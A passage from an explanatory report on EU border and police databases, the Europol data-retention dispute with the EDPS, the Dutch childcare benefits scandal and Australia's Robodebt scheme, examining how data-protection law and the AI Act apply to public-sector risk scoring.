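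Each component's grace period also depends on when that component started running. The shared matching service has been running since June 2026, so it can keep its grace period regardless of when ETIAS starts. A traveller in 2028 might then apply for a permit through fully tested screening software, but have their face compared at the border by a service that does not have to meet the same standard for almost three more years.

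### Security and data quality

In July 2025, Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports revealed the contents of a confidential 2024 EDPS audit of SIS. The auditors had found thousands of security flaws that they rated highly severe. Too many accounts had administrator-level access to the database, which an insider could have exploited. Sopra Steria, the maintenance contractor, had taken between eight months and more than five and a half years to fix some problems. The journalists found no evidence that anyone had stolen data.

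The audit is strong evidence that the EDPS can find serious faults under data-protection law, without waiting for the AI Act, but it also suggests that finding them is not enough. The flaws were ordinary software and access problems, and the contract already set deadlines for repairs. The AI Act's security requirements would cover only the AI components of such a database, so applying them earlier would have done little to secure SIS. Linking the databases may let an intruder reach more records through one weakness.

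Errors in the data are an older problem. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2019 that eu-LISA's automatic checks had produced about 3 million warnings of possible quality problems in SIS in a single month of 2017. Many of these may have been trivial, and most SIS records concern objects, not people. But only the country that entered an alert can correct it, and the auditors found that eu-LISA had no power to make countries do so.

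An accurate matching program can make a wrong record more harmful. If a consulate attaches one applicant's fingerprints to another's name, the shared service will reliably find those fingerprints and give officials the wrong name. The AI Act requires good training data for a high-risk system, but this requirement does not cover the records that the system searches. Data-protection law already requires those records to be accurate, and correcting them takes staff in national offices.

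### The EU–US framework on biometric queries

Since 2022 the United States has required countries in its Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens can visit without a visa, to enter into an "enhanced border security partnership" with its Department of Homeland Security. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2025), the department would gain access to national biometric records for immigration screening, and the United States expects the partnerships to be working by 31 December 2026.

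The EU wants common rules for these deals. The Council of the EU authorised negotiations on a framework agreement in *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640* (2025), and on 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign the result. The Council must still decide whether to sign, and Parliament must consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026) explains.

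The agreement would cover databases run by the member states, but would not let the United States query the EU's central databases, such as VIS, the EES, ETIAS, SIS and Eurodac. Actual exchanges would need a separate agreement between the United States and each member state. The first leaked draft was less clear about this limit, referring only to "information systems". The June draft said "national information systems", and Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) interprets the change as an attempt to exclude EU-wide databases, which the Council's mandate did not allow the Commission to offer.

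The boundary between national and EU databases protects people less than it seems to, because a government may keep fingerprints in a national file as well as sending them to an EU database. Whether the United States can query someone's prints may therefore depend on where else that government stored them. EU law forbids countries from passing SIS data to non-EU states, which should also protect the national copies of SIS. For national visa and asylum files, the bilateral agreements will matter more.

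The mandate also allows authorities to use the information later to address irregular migration and to fight serious crime and terrorism, if a bilateral agreement allows it and the work takes place in the context of border control. Riehle (2026) reports in *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes* that the EDPS regards the plan as the first EU agreement on large-scale sharing of personal data, including biometrics, for another country's border control.

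According to EDRi (2026), the draft that leaked in May provides for an automated query, which can be followed by indications that the traveller poses a risk. Statewatch reports that American negotiators opposed a ban on transferring sensitive data such as ethnic origin, arguing that other information may reveal it indirectly anyway. The ETIAS guidance board also recognised that other data can reveal sensitive traits, but concluded that officials should use less data.

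The Council's decision requires the agreement to be in line with the principles of the AI Act. Parliament can apply that standard before it votes, but an EU inspector could not rely on it to examine the software American officials use to assess travellers in the United States.

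## Europol's data holdings and the law that legalised them afterwards

The EDPS also supervises Europol, the police agency that can search Eurodac. In January 2022 it ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Less than six months later, before any deletion deadline had expired, the EU changed the law so that Europol could keep such data for longer. The EDPS sued, and in November 2026 the EU Court of Justice dismissed its case without deciding whether the change was lawful.

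### The duty to sort people into categories

National police forces send Europol data from their investigations, and Europol looks for connections between cases in different countries. Under the 2016 Europol Regulation, its analysts could analyse data about only six groups of people: suspects, potential future criminals, contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. An annex listed the types of data Europol could process about each group.

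Suppose the French police seize a drug dealer's phone and send Europol a copy. It contains messages from the dealer's suppliers, but also from a dentist and a child's teacher, who probably fit none of the six categories. An analyst has to separate the suppliers from the others before Europol can tell which data it may keep. The EDPS calls this step data subject categorisation.

The EDPS (2020) told Europol's parliamentary scrutiny group that these limits are generally stricter than those for national police forces. Police in Paris could therefore lawfully hold a copy of the phone's data that Europol could not.

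### The inquiry and the 2020 admonishment

On 1 April 2019, Europol's executive director told the EDPS about "major compliance issues" with large datasets, and the EDPS opened an inquiry at the end of that month.

The EDPS (2020) found that Europol was also doing general criminal analysis on a computer system meant for digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from devices. Member states were sending so much data that analysts often did not know what a dataset contained until they extracted the relevant parts. Some datasets came from a known suspect, so everyone in them had at least some link to that person. Others were long lists of people who mostly had no connection with any crime. After a series of apparently related attacks, for example, Europol compared such lists to look for possible perpetrators.

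Europol stored the datasets for several years, even after extraction, so that analysts could return to them with a new lead. The EDPS concluded that Europol very likely held data on people it had no right to hold data on, but could not say how many. It warned that police across the EU might wrongly link someone to a crime, which could affect that person's family life, job and freedom to travel. TechCentral.ie's *Europol ordered to delete huge cache of unlawfully stored data* (2022) repeated the *Guardian*'s figures for the whole collection, at least four petabytes of data on at least 250,000 people.

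On 17 September 2020 the EDPS admonished Europol, the first time it had used this power. The admonishment was a formal finding that Europol had broken the rules, but the EDPS did not order Europol to delete any data. It considered such an order disproportionate at that stage, because Europol was better placed to find a solution that protected people without harming its investigations.

### The dispute over a time limit

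Europol presented an action plan two months later, according to the EDPS's *Decision on the retention by Europol of datasets lacking Data Subject Categorisation*. National police would flag unsorted datasets, only the staff sorting them would have access, and Europol would review every quarter whether it still needed them. Europol also confirmed that, once these controls were working, it would not use unsorted data in its analyses, search them for matches with new information or share them.

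These were useful safeguards, but Europol could still store the data indefinitely. In April 2021 the EDPS told Europol to set a maximum storage period with immediate effect. Europol refused in June, arguing that a standard limit would hamper live investigations. In July the EDPS announced that it intended to set a six-month limit itself.

By then, legislators were revising the Europol Regulation. In October Europol asked the EDPS to postpone any deletion order until the new law took effect. In the meantime, it offered to sort data within 12 months, or 18 in justified cases, but wanted no fixed time limit for data from a specific investigation it was supporting.

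In an order sent on 3 January 2022, the EDPS gave Europol six months to sort each dataset it received from 4 January onwards, and 12 months to sort the backlog (EDPS, 2022). Europol had to erase whatever was still unsorted after that and report on its progress every three months. The EDPS could not fine Europol for disobeying.

### Europol's need for the data

Europol said the order would affect its ability to analyse "large and complex datasets" for national police forces, Euronews (2022) reported. It also said its work on terrorism, cybercrime, drug trafficking and child abuse frequently takes more than six months, according to Arab News' *Europol told to erase data on individuals not linked to crime*. IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022) quotes the EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, as calling the order's potential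 risk "huge".

The order's six-month limit applied only to sorting data. Once an analyst had recorded someone as a suspect or witness, Europol could keep the record under its usual rules, so the length of an investigation is a weak argument against the order. The EDPS believed six months was enough time to extract the critical data.

Europol's better argument was that data may prove important only later. A number in the dealer's phone may mean nothing in 2021 and turn out in 2023 to belong to a hired killer. Europol pointed out that criminal networks commonly operate for more than ten years. Its analysts also told the EDPS that they needed the original datasets to check and trace their conclusions. Such checks can help a defendant as well as the police.

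However, this argument would justify keeping data about almost anyone, because almost anyone's data could become useful one day. The 2016 regulation already barred Europol from keeping data about people outside the six categories just because it might be useful later. Member states that considered this too strict could try to change the law, and they did.

### What the 2022 amendment changed

The European Commission proposed reforming the Europol Regulation in December 2020, three months after the admonishment and before the deletion order. The order gave legislators the new problem of what to do with the data Europol already held. France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, worked towards a legal solution, and member states called the data crucial for their investigations, according to Agence Europe.

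The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022. Under the order, the first new datasets would have reached their six-month limit the following week, and Europol would have had until January 2023 to sort the backlog.

| | Europol's offer, October 2021 | EDPS order, January 2022 | Amended regulation, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sort a new dataset | 12 months, or up to 18 in justified cases | 6 months | 18 months, or up to 3 years in justified cases |
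| Data from a specific investigation | As long as Europol supports the investigation | 6 months | As long as Europol supports the investigation, if it cannot do so without the data |
| Data Europol already held | No deletion order before the new law | 12 months to sort or erase | Europol may keep using them under transitional rules |

Legislators thus gave Europol more time than it had requested from the EDPS.

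The transitional rules are in Articles 74a and 74b. Article 74a covers old data from investigations that were still under way. The country that had supplied the data could confirm that it was entitled to use them and ask Europol to keep supporting the investigation. Europol then had to assess whether it could help without the data, and send the assessment to the EDPS for information. Article 74b allowed Europol to continue sorting other old datasets under longer time limits.

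No court had set the order aside, although Agence Europe described it as "annulled". The order had some effect, since Europol deleted some of the data (Campos Sánchez-Bordona, 2025, *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona*). But it lost its main legal basis, because after June 2022 the EDPS could no longer object to an old dataset merely because Europol had left it unsorted for more than six months.

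Critics call this retroactive legalisation. The new articles authorised Europol to use the data only from June 2022 onwards, but they covered data it had received under the earlier, stricter rules. This differs from a grace period because Europol had already broken an existing standard when legislators relaxed it. The 2016 rules protected the dentist whose details were in the dealer's phone when the police sent the copy to The Hague, but the new articles removed part of that protection while Europol still held the data.

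A regulator's order should not prevent a parliament from changing a law, and supporters could openly defend this change as necessary for fighting crime. But legislators could have applied the longer limits only to new data and left the EDPS's order to remedy the breach in force for the backlog. By including old data, they gave agencies that expect a more favourable law a reason to resist a supervisor's order.

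### The EDPS's lawsuit

The EDPS sued the European Parliament and the Council on 16 September 2022 to have the two articles annulled. It argued that legislators had undermined its independence by retroactively making its decision against Europol ineffective. Its formal powers did not change, but a supervisor may hesitate to issue a difficult order that it expects legislators to undo.

The courts never reached that argument because they first had to decide whether the EDPS could sue. Under the EU treaties, member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law. Most others must show that the law directly concerns them. In *EDPS v Parliament and Council* (September 2023), the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation.

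eucrim's *General Court* summarises the main reasons. The EDPS had kept all its tasks and powers. Its order was an administrative decision, which cannot dictate the content of legislation. And the new articles left Europol some discretion over how to analyse the data, so they did not automatically cancel the order.

The EDPS appealed. Riehle explains in *AG* that the EDPS relied partly on a 1990 judgment that had allowed the European Parliament to sue to protect its own powers, although the treaty did not then give it that right. In May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, concluded that the EDPS could sue.

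The court disagreed and upheld the lower court's ruling on 17 November 2026. Baldari (2026) reports in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati* that the judges noted that the EDPS is not a "constitutional body" and so has a limited mandate. In *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, published on a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) objected that the EDPS had complained about the new law making its use of its formal powers pointless, not about losing those powers.

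The judgment did not settle whether the articles are valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respects fundamental rights. It is hard to see who will now bring those questions to the court. Parliament and the Council adopted the law themselves, and the time limit for the Commission or a member state to challenge it directly expired in 2022. An individual could still question its validity in a case about their own data, much as the Ligue des droits humains tested the airline-passenger directive by challenging Belgian law. But that person would first have to find out that Europol held their data, which might be in a copy of someone else's phone.

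### Machine learning on Europol's data

In November 2019 Europol told the EDPS that most of its research on large datasets aimed to organise unstructured data, make them searchable, extract details such as names, translate text and flag relevant content with machine learning. These tools help analysts find material, and none of the uses Europol listed involved predicting what a person would do.

Such software could shorten the sorting that Europol said took so long, but it has to process everyone's data to find the few relevant people. It can also make mistakes. In its 2020 decision, the EDPS warned that repeatedly filtering a dataset could strip out context and increase bias in the analysis.

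The restrictions in Europol's action plan applied to unsorted data whether or not an analyst used machine learning. The 2022 amendment added separate rules for research and expressly allowed Europol to use personal data to train and test algorithms. The executive director must approve each project after an assessment of the risks to people's data, and Europol must inform the EDPS before the project begins. Staff must work on a copy of the data in an isolated environment and delete it when the project ends. They may not use the project to make decisions about the people in the data.

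Europol's own databases are not among the Annex X systems, so any high-risk AI it already uses would fall under the August 2030 deadline for public authorities. Testing under the AI Act could show, for instance, whether a tool extracts Arabic names less reliably than French ones. But the Act does not limit how long Europol may keep a dataset, so applying it earlier would not have prevented this dispute.

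### New powers proposed in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Europol Regulation. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, writes that the proposal would expand Europol's cooperation with private companies and the obligations to give it data, without fixing existing weaknesses in its accountability. According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), the proposal would give Europol unprecedented access to data about current and potential cross-border investigations, as part of a wider plan to use more AI in policing.

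After a press investigation, the campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS in July to ban unlawful data processing at Europol, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). In November, Oren's *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (2026) reported that the EDPS had opened another investigation into the agency's handling of sensitive data. If that investigation leads to an order, Europol may again be able to ask the EDPS to wait for a new law.

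## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. In the same period the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and told some of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Legislators did not relax the rules for the tax authority, as they did for Europol after it broke them, but the authority still violated data-protection law for years while the regulator tried to find out what it was doing.

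### How the model selected parents

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and usually checks the claim much later, so a parent who turns out not to qualify can owe a large sum. Advance payment also attracts fraud. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash. Politicians had wanted a tougher approach to fraud since 2011, and this case strengthened their demands.

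The model learned from earlier claims to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It gave claims a risk score, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Income was another input, and the government acknowledged in 2021 that the model had selected low-income parents more often.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authority suspended the selected parents' benefits and asked them for more evidence. The official handling the case did not know what information had produced the score, and so could not tell whether the model had found a real problem. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

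Nationality has some bearing on a claim, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and the grounds for lawful residence depend partly on nationality. But a yes-or-no entry for Dutch citizenship cannot show whether a foreigner is a lawful resident. The regulator concluded that the tax authority could have used less intrusive data.

### How small errors became large debts

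The model selected people for officials to check, and the recovery rules determined how much those people had to repay after a mistake. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,800 and the parent must pay €1,200, but the parent pays only €900. The parent should return €270, which reduces the benefit in proportion to the costs actually paid, but the tax authority would have demanded the whole €10,800.

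A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. The authority demanded the money at once and refused a personal payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The AI Incident Database reposts a news feature about a student and mother of three children under six who received a bill for more than €100,000 and went through a nine-year ordeal.

The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce the repayment. The wording of the law had not changed, so the court could have interpreted it this way from the start.

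The tax authority also had an incentive to be strict. According to Amnesty International, its anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its costs, whether or not the accusations were correct.

Many parents got into trouble without the model being involved. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to investigate organised fraud, and the team looked into childcare agencies and the parents who used them. Staff on these cases looked up parents' nationalities themselves. If the authority suspected an agency, it could stop benefits for all of that agency's customers.

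The model therefore cannot be assigned a fixed share of the harm, and Amnesty does not try to assign one. If the recovery rules had been fair, a biased model would still have subjected foreign parents to more checks, but most of their debts would have been small. The authority would still have ruined families under the strict rules if it had selected parents at random, though fewer of those families would have been foreign.

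### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tax authority | Introduces the model and the organised-fraud team |
| 2014 | Parents in Eindhoven and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez | Begin to contest the loss of benefits at a childminding agency |
| 2016 | The Eindhoven agency | Finds that the tax authority lists parents' second nationalities |
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority | Advises managers to compensate the Eindhoven parents, without success |
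| April 2017 | Data-protection authority | Receives a first tip about nationality |
| July 2017 | Tax authority | Denies holding Dutch parents' second nationalities or selecting parents by nationality |
| August 2017 | National ombudsman | Calls the authority's approach disproportionately harsh |
| 2018 | RTL Nieuws, *Trouw* and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten | Bring the affair to public attention |
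| October 2018 | Tax authority | Removes nationality from the model |
| April 2019 | The authority's head of benefits | Admits that the 2017 denial was wrong or incomplete |
| 2020 | Tax authority | Stops using the model |

People who dealt with many parents at once were the first to see a pattern, since each parent saw only their own letters. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. Nobody outside the tax authority could see the model, so these early complaints concerned the authority's spreadsheets and its treatment of particular agencies.

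The regulator's inquiry was slow partly because it relied on the tax authority for answers. On 25 April 2019, two years after the first tip, the regulator's inspectors visited the benefits office, questioned staff and looked at the computer systems. In July they sent more questions. The reply took so long that they formally demanded it by 20 September, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, an internal note. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said that the tax authority had misled his agency several times (Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*).

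### The laws that the tax authority broke

The Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully in three ways. It had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator also judged the last two discriminatory. Together, the three practices broke the Dutch data-protection act and the GDPR, which replaced it on 25 May 2018.

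The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for these breaches on 25 November 2021 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). The minister was Wopke Hoekstra, whom the regulator summoned over the visa scores less than two years later. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, the tax authority should have erased the data on second nationalities in January 2014. Wolfsen considered the breaches especially serious because citizens have no choice about dealing with the government (Nextens). In April 2022 the regulator imposed a second fine, of €3.7 million, for a blacklist on which the tax authority had recorded suspicions of fraud about some 270,000 people.

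Equality law also applied. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 parents' complaints and found racial discrimination in 28 of them, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a government progress report. The discrimination was indirect in 27 of those cases. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often the authority discriminated against parents in general.

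A parliamentary committee investigated the wider affair in 2020 and concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also the parliament that had passed the strict law and the administrative judges who had upheld it. Parents had a right to appeal throughout, but until October 2019 the highest court usually agreed with the tax authority.

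### Recognition and compensation

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000. The basic formula is 25% of the amount the parent lost, plus €500 for every six months the problems lasted. On average, parents received about €40,400, and 1,864 received more than €90,000. The total paid is more than €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion, about four thousand times the first fine. This budget includes debt relief and further damages.

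The number of parents recognised as victims is probably a poor measure of how many the state harmed. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised these parents because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefit without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. But the authority's records showed that many had received one, and officials warned about this from the start. According to NRC's sources, the state secretaries responsible did not let the compensation staff use the records. Government auditors later found the records reliable.

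NRC relied on seven sources and internal documents. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the finding, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that the mistake delayed help for real victims.

Some of those victims are still waiting. In September 2026 the main foundation handling claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month but needed to reach at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state secretary responsible is Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose advice the tax authority ignored in 2017. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the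 government will probably miss its target of finishing by the end of 2027 and a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

The state may also owe more to the victims' children. The children of one victim sued the state, and a court in The Hague held it liable for the harm they had suffered. MPs asked the government about the ruling in December (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). Thousands of children from affected families went into care and still do not know the exact grounds, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026).

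### Why the SyRI challenge succeeded

While these parents were losing their appeals, campaigners defeated another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), in a single lawsuit. SyRI let public bodies combine their data to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. A 2014 law allowed them to use 17 categories of data, including employment, benefits, debts and housing. The software compared the combined data with a risk model and flagged people who might deserve an investigation. The government did not inform those people, and it had used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods.

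Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants. The court held that a law permitting such a large intrusion needed better safeguards and more transparency. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

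Secrecy helped the claimants in the SyRI case because the state had to justify the intrusion, and they did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The parents, by contrast, were appealing against individual decisions, and judges asked whether they had paid their share of the childcare costs. The risk model was not an issue in those cases. It also had no law of its own for campaigners to challenge, and few people knew it existed.

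The SyRI judgment shows that a court can stop an opaque system without an AI-specific law. However, the case depended on a public statute and well-organised claimants, and the judgment came more than five years after the statute was introduced.

### What the AI Act could have exposed

The AI Act would clearly have covered the childcare model, which learned from data, profiled people and influenced their benefits. The Act's simplest duty, documenting the model's inputs, would have been the most useful. An inspector with the technical documentation could have seen "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" listed as an input in April 2017, when the first tip arrived. The Act would also have required a check for bias before first use. The older data-protection act did not generally require an impact assessment, and Amnesty found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights.

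Public registration could have let González Pérez or a journalist read in the EU database which data the model used. Parents would have received notice of the model and could have asked what part it had played in a decision. Officials reviewing the claims would have needed enough information to interpret a score, which this system did not give them.

Most of these duties depend on the agency's honesty, or at least on its knowledge of its own systems. The tax authority developed and used the model, so it would have written the documentation, the impact assessment and the register entry. In 2017 it gave the regulator a false answer about nationality. Whether someone lied or did not know, the authority could have made the same false statement on a registration form.

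Automatic logs and training data are harder to falsify. With direct access to them, an inspector could have compared how often the model selected Dutch and foreign parents without asking the tax authority. But data-protection law already allowed the regulator to enter the building and inspect the systems, and the regulator took two years to do so. Records are also useless if the people in charge do not let staff consult them, as happened with the letters to parents.

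If the Act had applied from 2013, it could probably have exposed the discriminatory input years earlier, but it would have prevented much less of the financial ruin. It would not have changed the recovery rules or stopped officials from looking up nationalities in a spreadsheet.

A grace period would have mattered for this input. If a similar model were introduced in spring 2027, the grace period could last more than three years, about as long as the Dutch regulator took to publish its findings after the first tip.

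### The algorithm register and later cases

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, partly in response to the scandal. Agencies describe their own systems, and at first no law required them to register them. The register makes it easier to ask questions about a known system, such as the foreign ministry's visa tool, but it does not show which systems are missing.

In its annual report for 2023, the data-protection authority said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)). The student-finance agency DUO, for example, used a simple risk score to help select about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. DUO had never properly tested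 whether its criteria worked. After journalists found in 2023 that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant families, the government commissioned an investigation and later set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

Amsterdam had a better experience because it tested its model before adopting it. The city wanted the model to select welfare applications for investigation. When staff checked an early version for bias, they found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. They corrected the training data and ran a pilot on real applications in 2023, but the model then wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city abandoned it. This is close to what the AI Act's testing duties should achieve, and Amsterdam did it without a legal deadline.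 However, an agency under pressure to recover money may not be willing, as Amsterdam was, to publish an embarrassing result and give up a project after years of work.

Other agencies continued to profile people for fraud. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to the NL Times article *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

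## Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to collect supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Unlike Dutch parents, who mostly lost their appeals over childcare benefits, Australians who challenged their debts often won, but the government kept using the same unlawful method on everyone else. Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services operated Robodebt and paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, while Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law.

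### How income averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. Robodebt spread that total evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose Mia earns A$20,800 from eight fortnights of seasonal work and has no job for the other 18 fortnights of the year. During those 18, she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. To simplify the real rules, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100 that she earns in a fortnight.

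| For the 18 fortnights on benefit | Mia's real situation | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $20,800 ÷ 26 = $800 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($800 − $100) × 0.5 = $350 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $200 |
| Benefit due in total | $9,900 | $3,600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $6,300 |

Human Services would also have added a 10% "recovery fee", so Mia would have received a bill for $6,930 although she owed nothing. Averaging understates her income in the eight fortnights she worked, but this does not help her because she claimed no benefit then.

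The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits do not. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official 2014 figures showing that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. It also quotes a student who had worked full-time for six months before claiming a study allowance. The department had spread the student's wages over the whole year.

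Human Services knew about the problem before the launch. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an official calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but a method that so rarely gives the right amount is a poor way to decide what people owe.

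### What automation changed

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that officials used to select the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. They averaged income fairly rarely, usually when the recipient agreed or other evidence pointed to a steady income.

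Under Robodebt, officials stopped making these enquiries. The department gave recipients an income figure, and they had to prove it wrong. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed they owed the money. The scheme covered benefits going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips several years old.

About 60% of the 2,600 people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed. Failing to respond would therefore commonly lead to a debt. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, but a manager stopped it.

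Removing the manual checks allowed the department to pursue many more people. By late 2016 it was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases it had previously handled in a year. It collected debts by reducing people's benefits, taking their tax refunds and hiring debt collectors.

Robodebt applied fixed rules that people had written and did not use machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the official inquiry's description of the system as "extremely rigid". In February 2017 the department restored a manual step before each averaged calculation. The debts were still unlawful, because the official still used the average and the recipient still had to disprove it.

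### The legal advice of 2014

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the first legal warning to late 2014, when lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaged income might not be consistent with the law. The law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, learned from a briefing that the proposal would need new legislation. He agreed that officials should develop the proposal.

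By early March, Human Services had removed averaging from the description of the proposal. The new text stated that no legislation was needed and that the way officials assessed income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The lawyers' advice did not stop the scheme because they worked for Social Services, while Human Services ran it. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, told the Royal Commission that she had not known Human Services would go ahead with averaging. The commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided enquiring too closely because the minister wanted the proposal to proceed. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal was no longer said to need legislation.

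The commission recommended that future proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. If the 2014 advice had been attached, ministers could still have approved averaging, but they would almost certainly have known about the legal problem.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

Anyone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. In his 2024 speech, Kyrou, then the tribunal's president, counted 431 decisions from 2016 to 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the use of averaging and about 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

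In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, invited the department to a hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions. The department did not attend and left two of them unanswered. Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal, but the department did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. The official who ran its internal reviews later admitted never having read it (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

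A successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt. The tribunal heard these cases in private, did not publish its decisions, and did not have to follow them in later cases. The department never appealed these decisions to the tribunal's second level, where the tribunal usually published its rulings. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against one such appeal warned that the appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

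Human Services justified continuing to use averaging by pointing out that some tribunal members accepted it. But the disagreement among members was a reason to ask a court for a final answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a 2021 Federal Court judgment that the government could have prevented the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or challenging them in court.

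The Administrative Review Council could have looked for patterns in the tribunal's decisions, but the government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

### The ombudsman's inquiry

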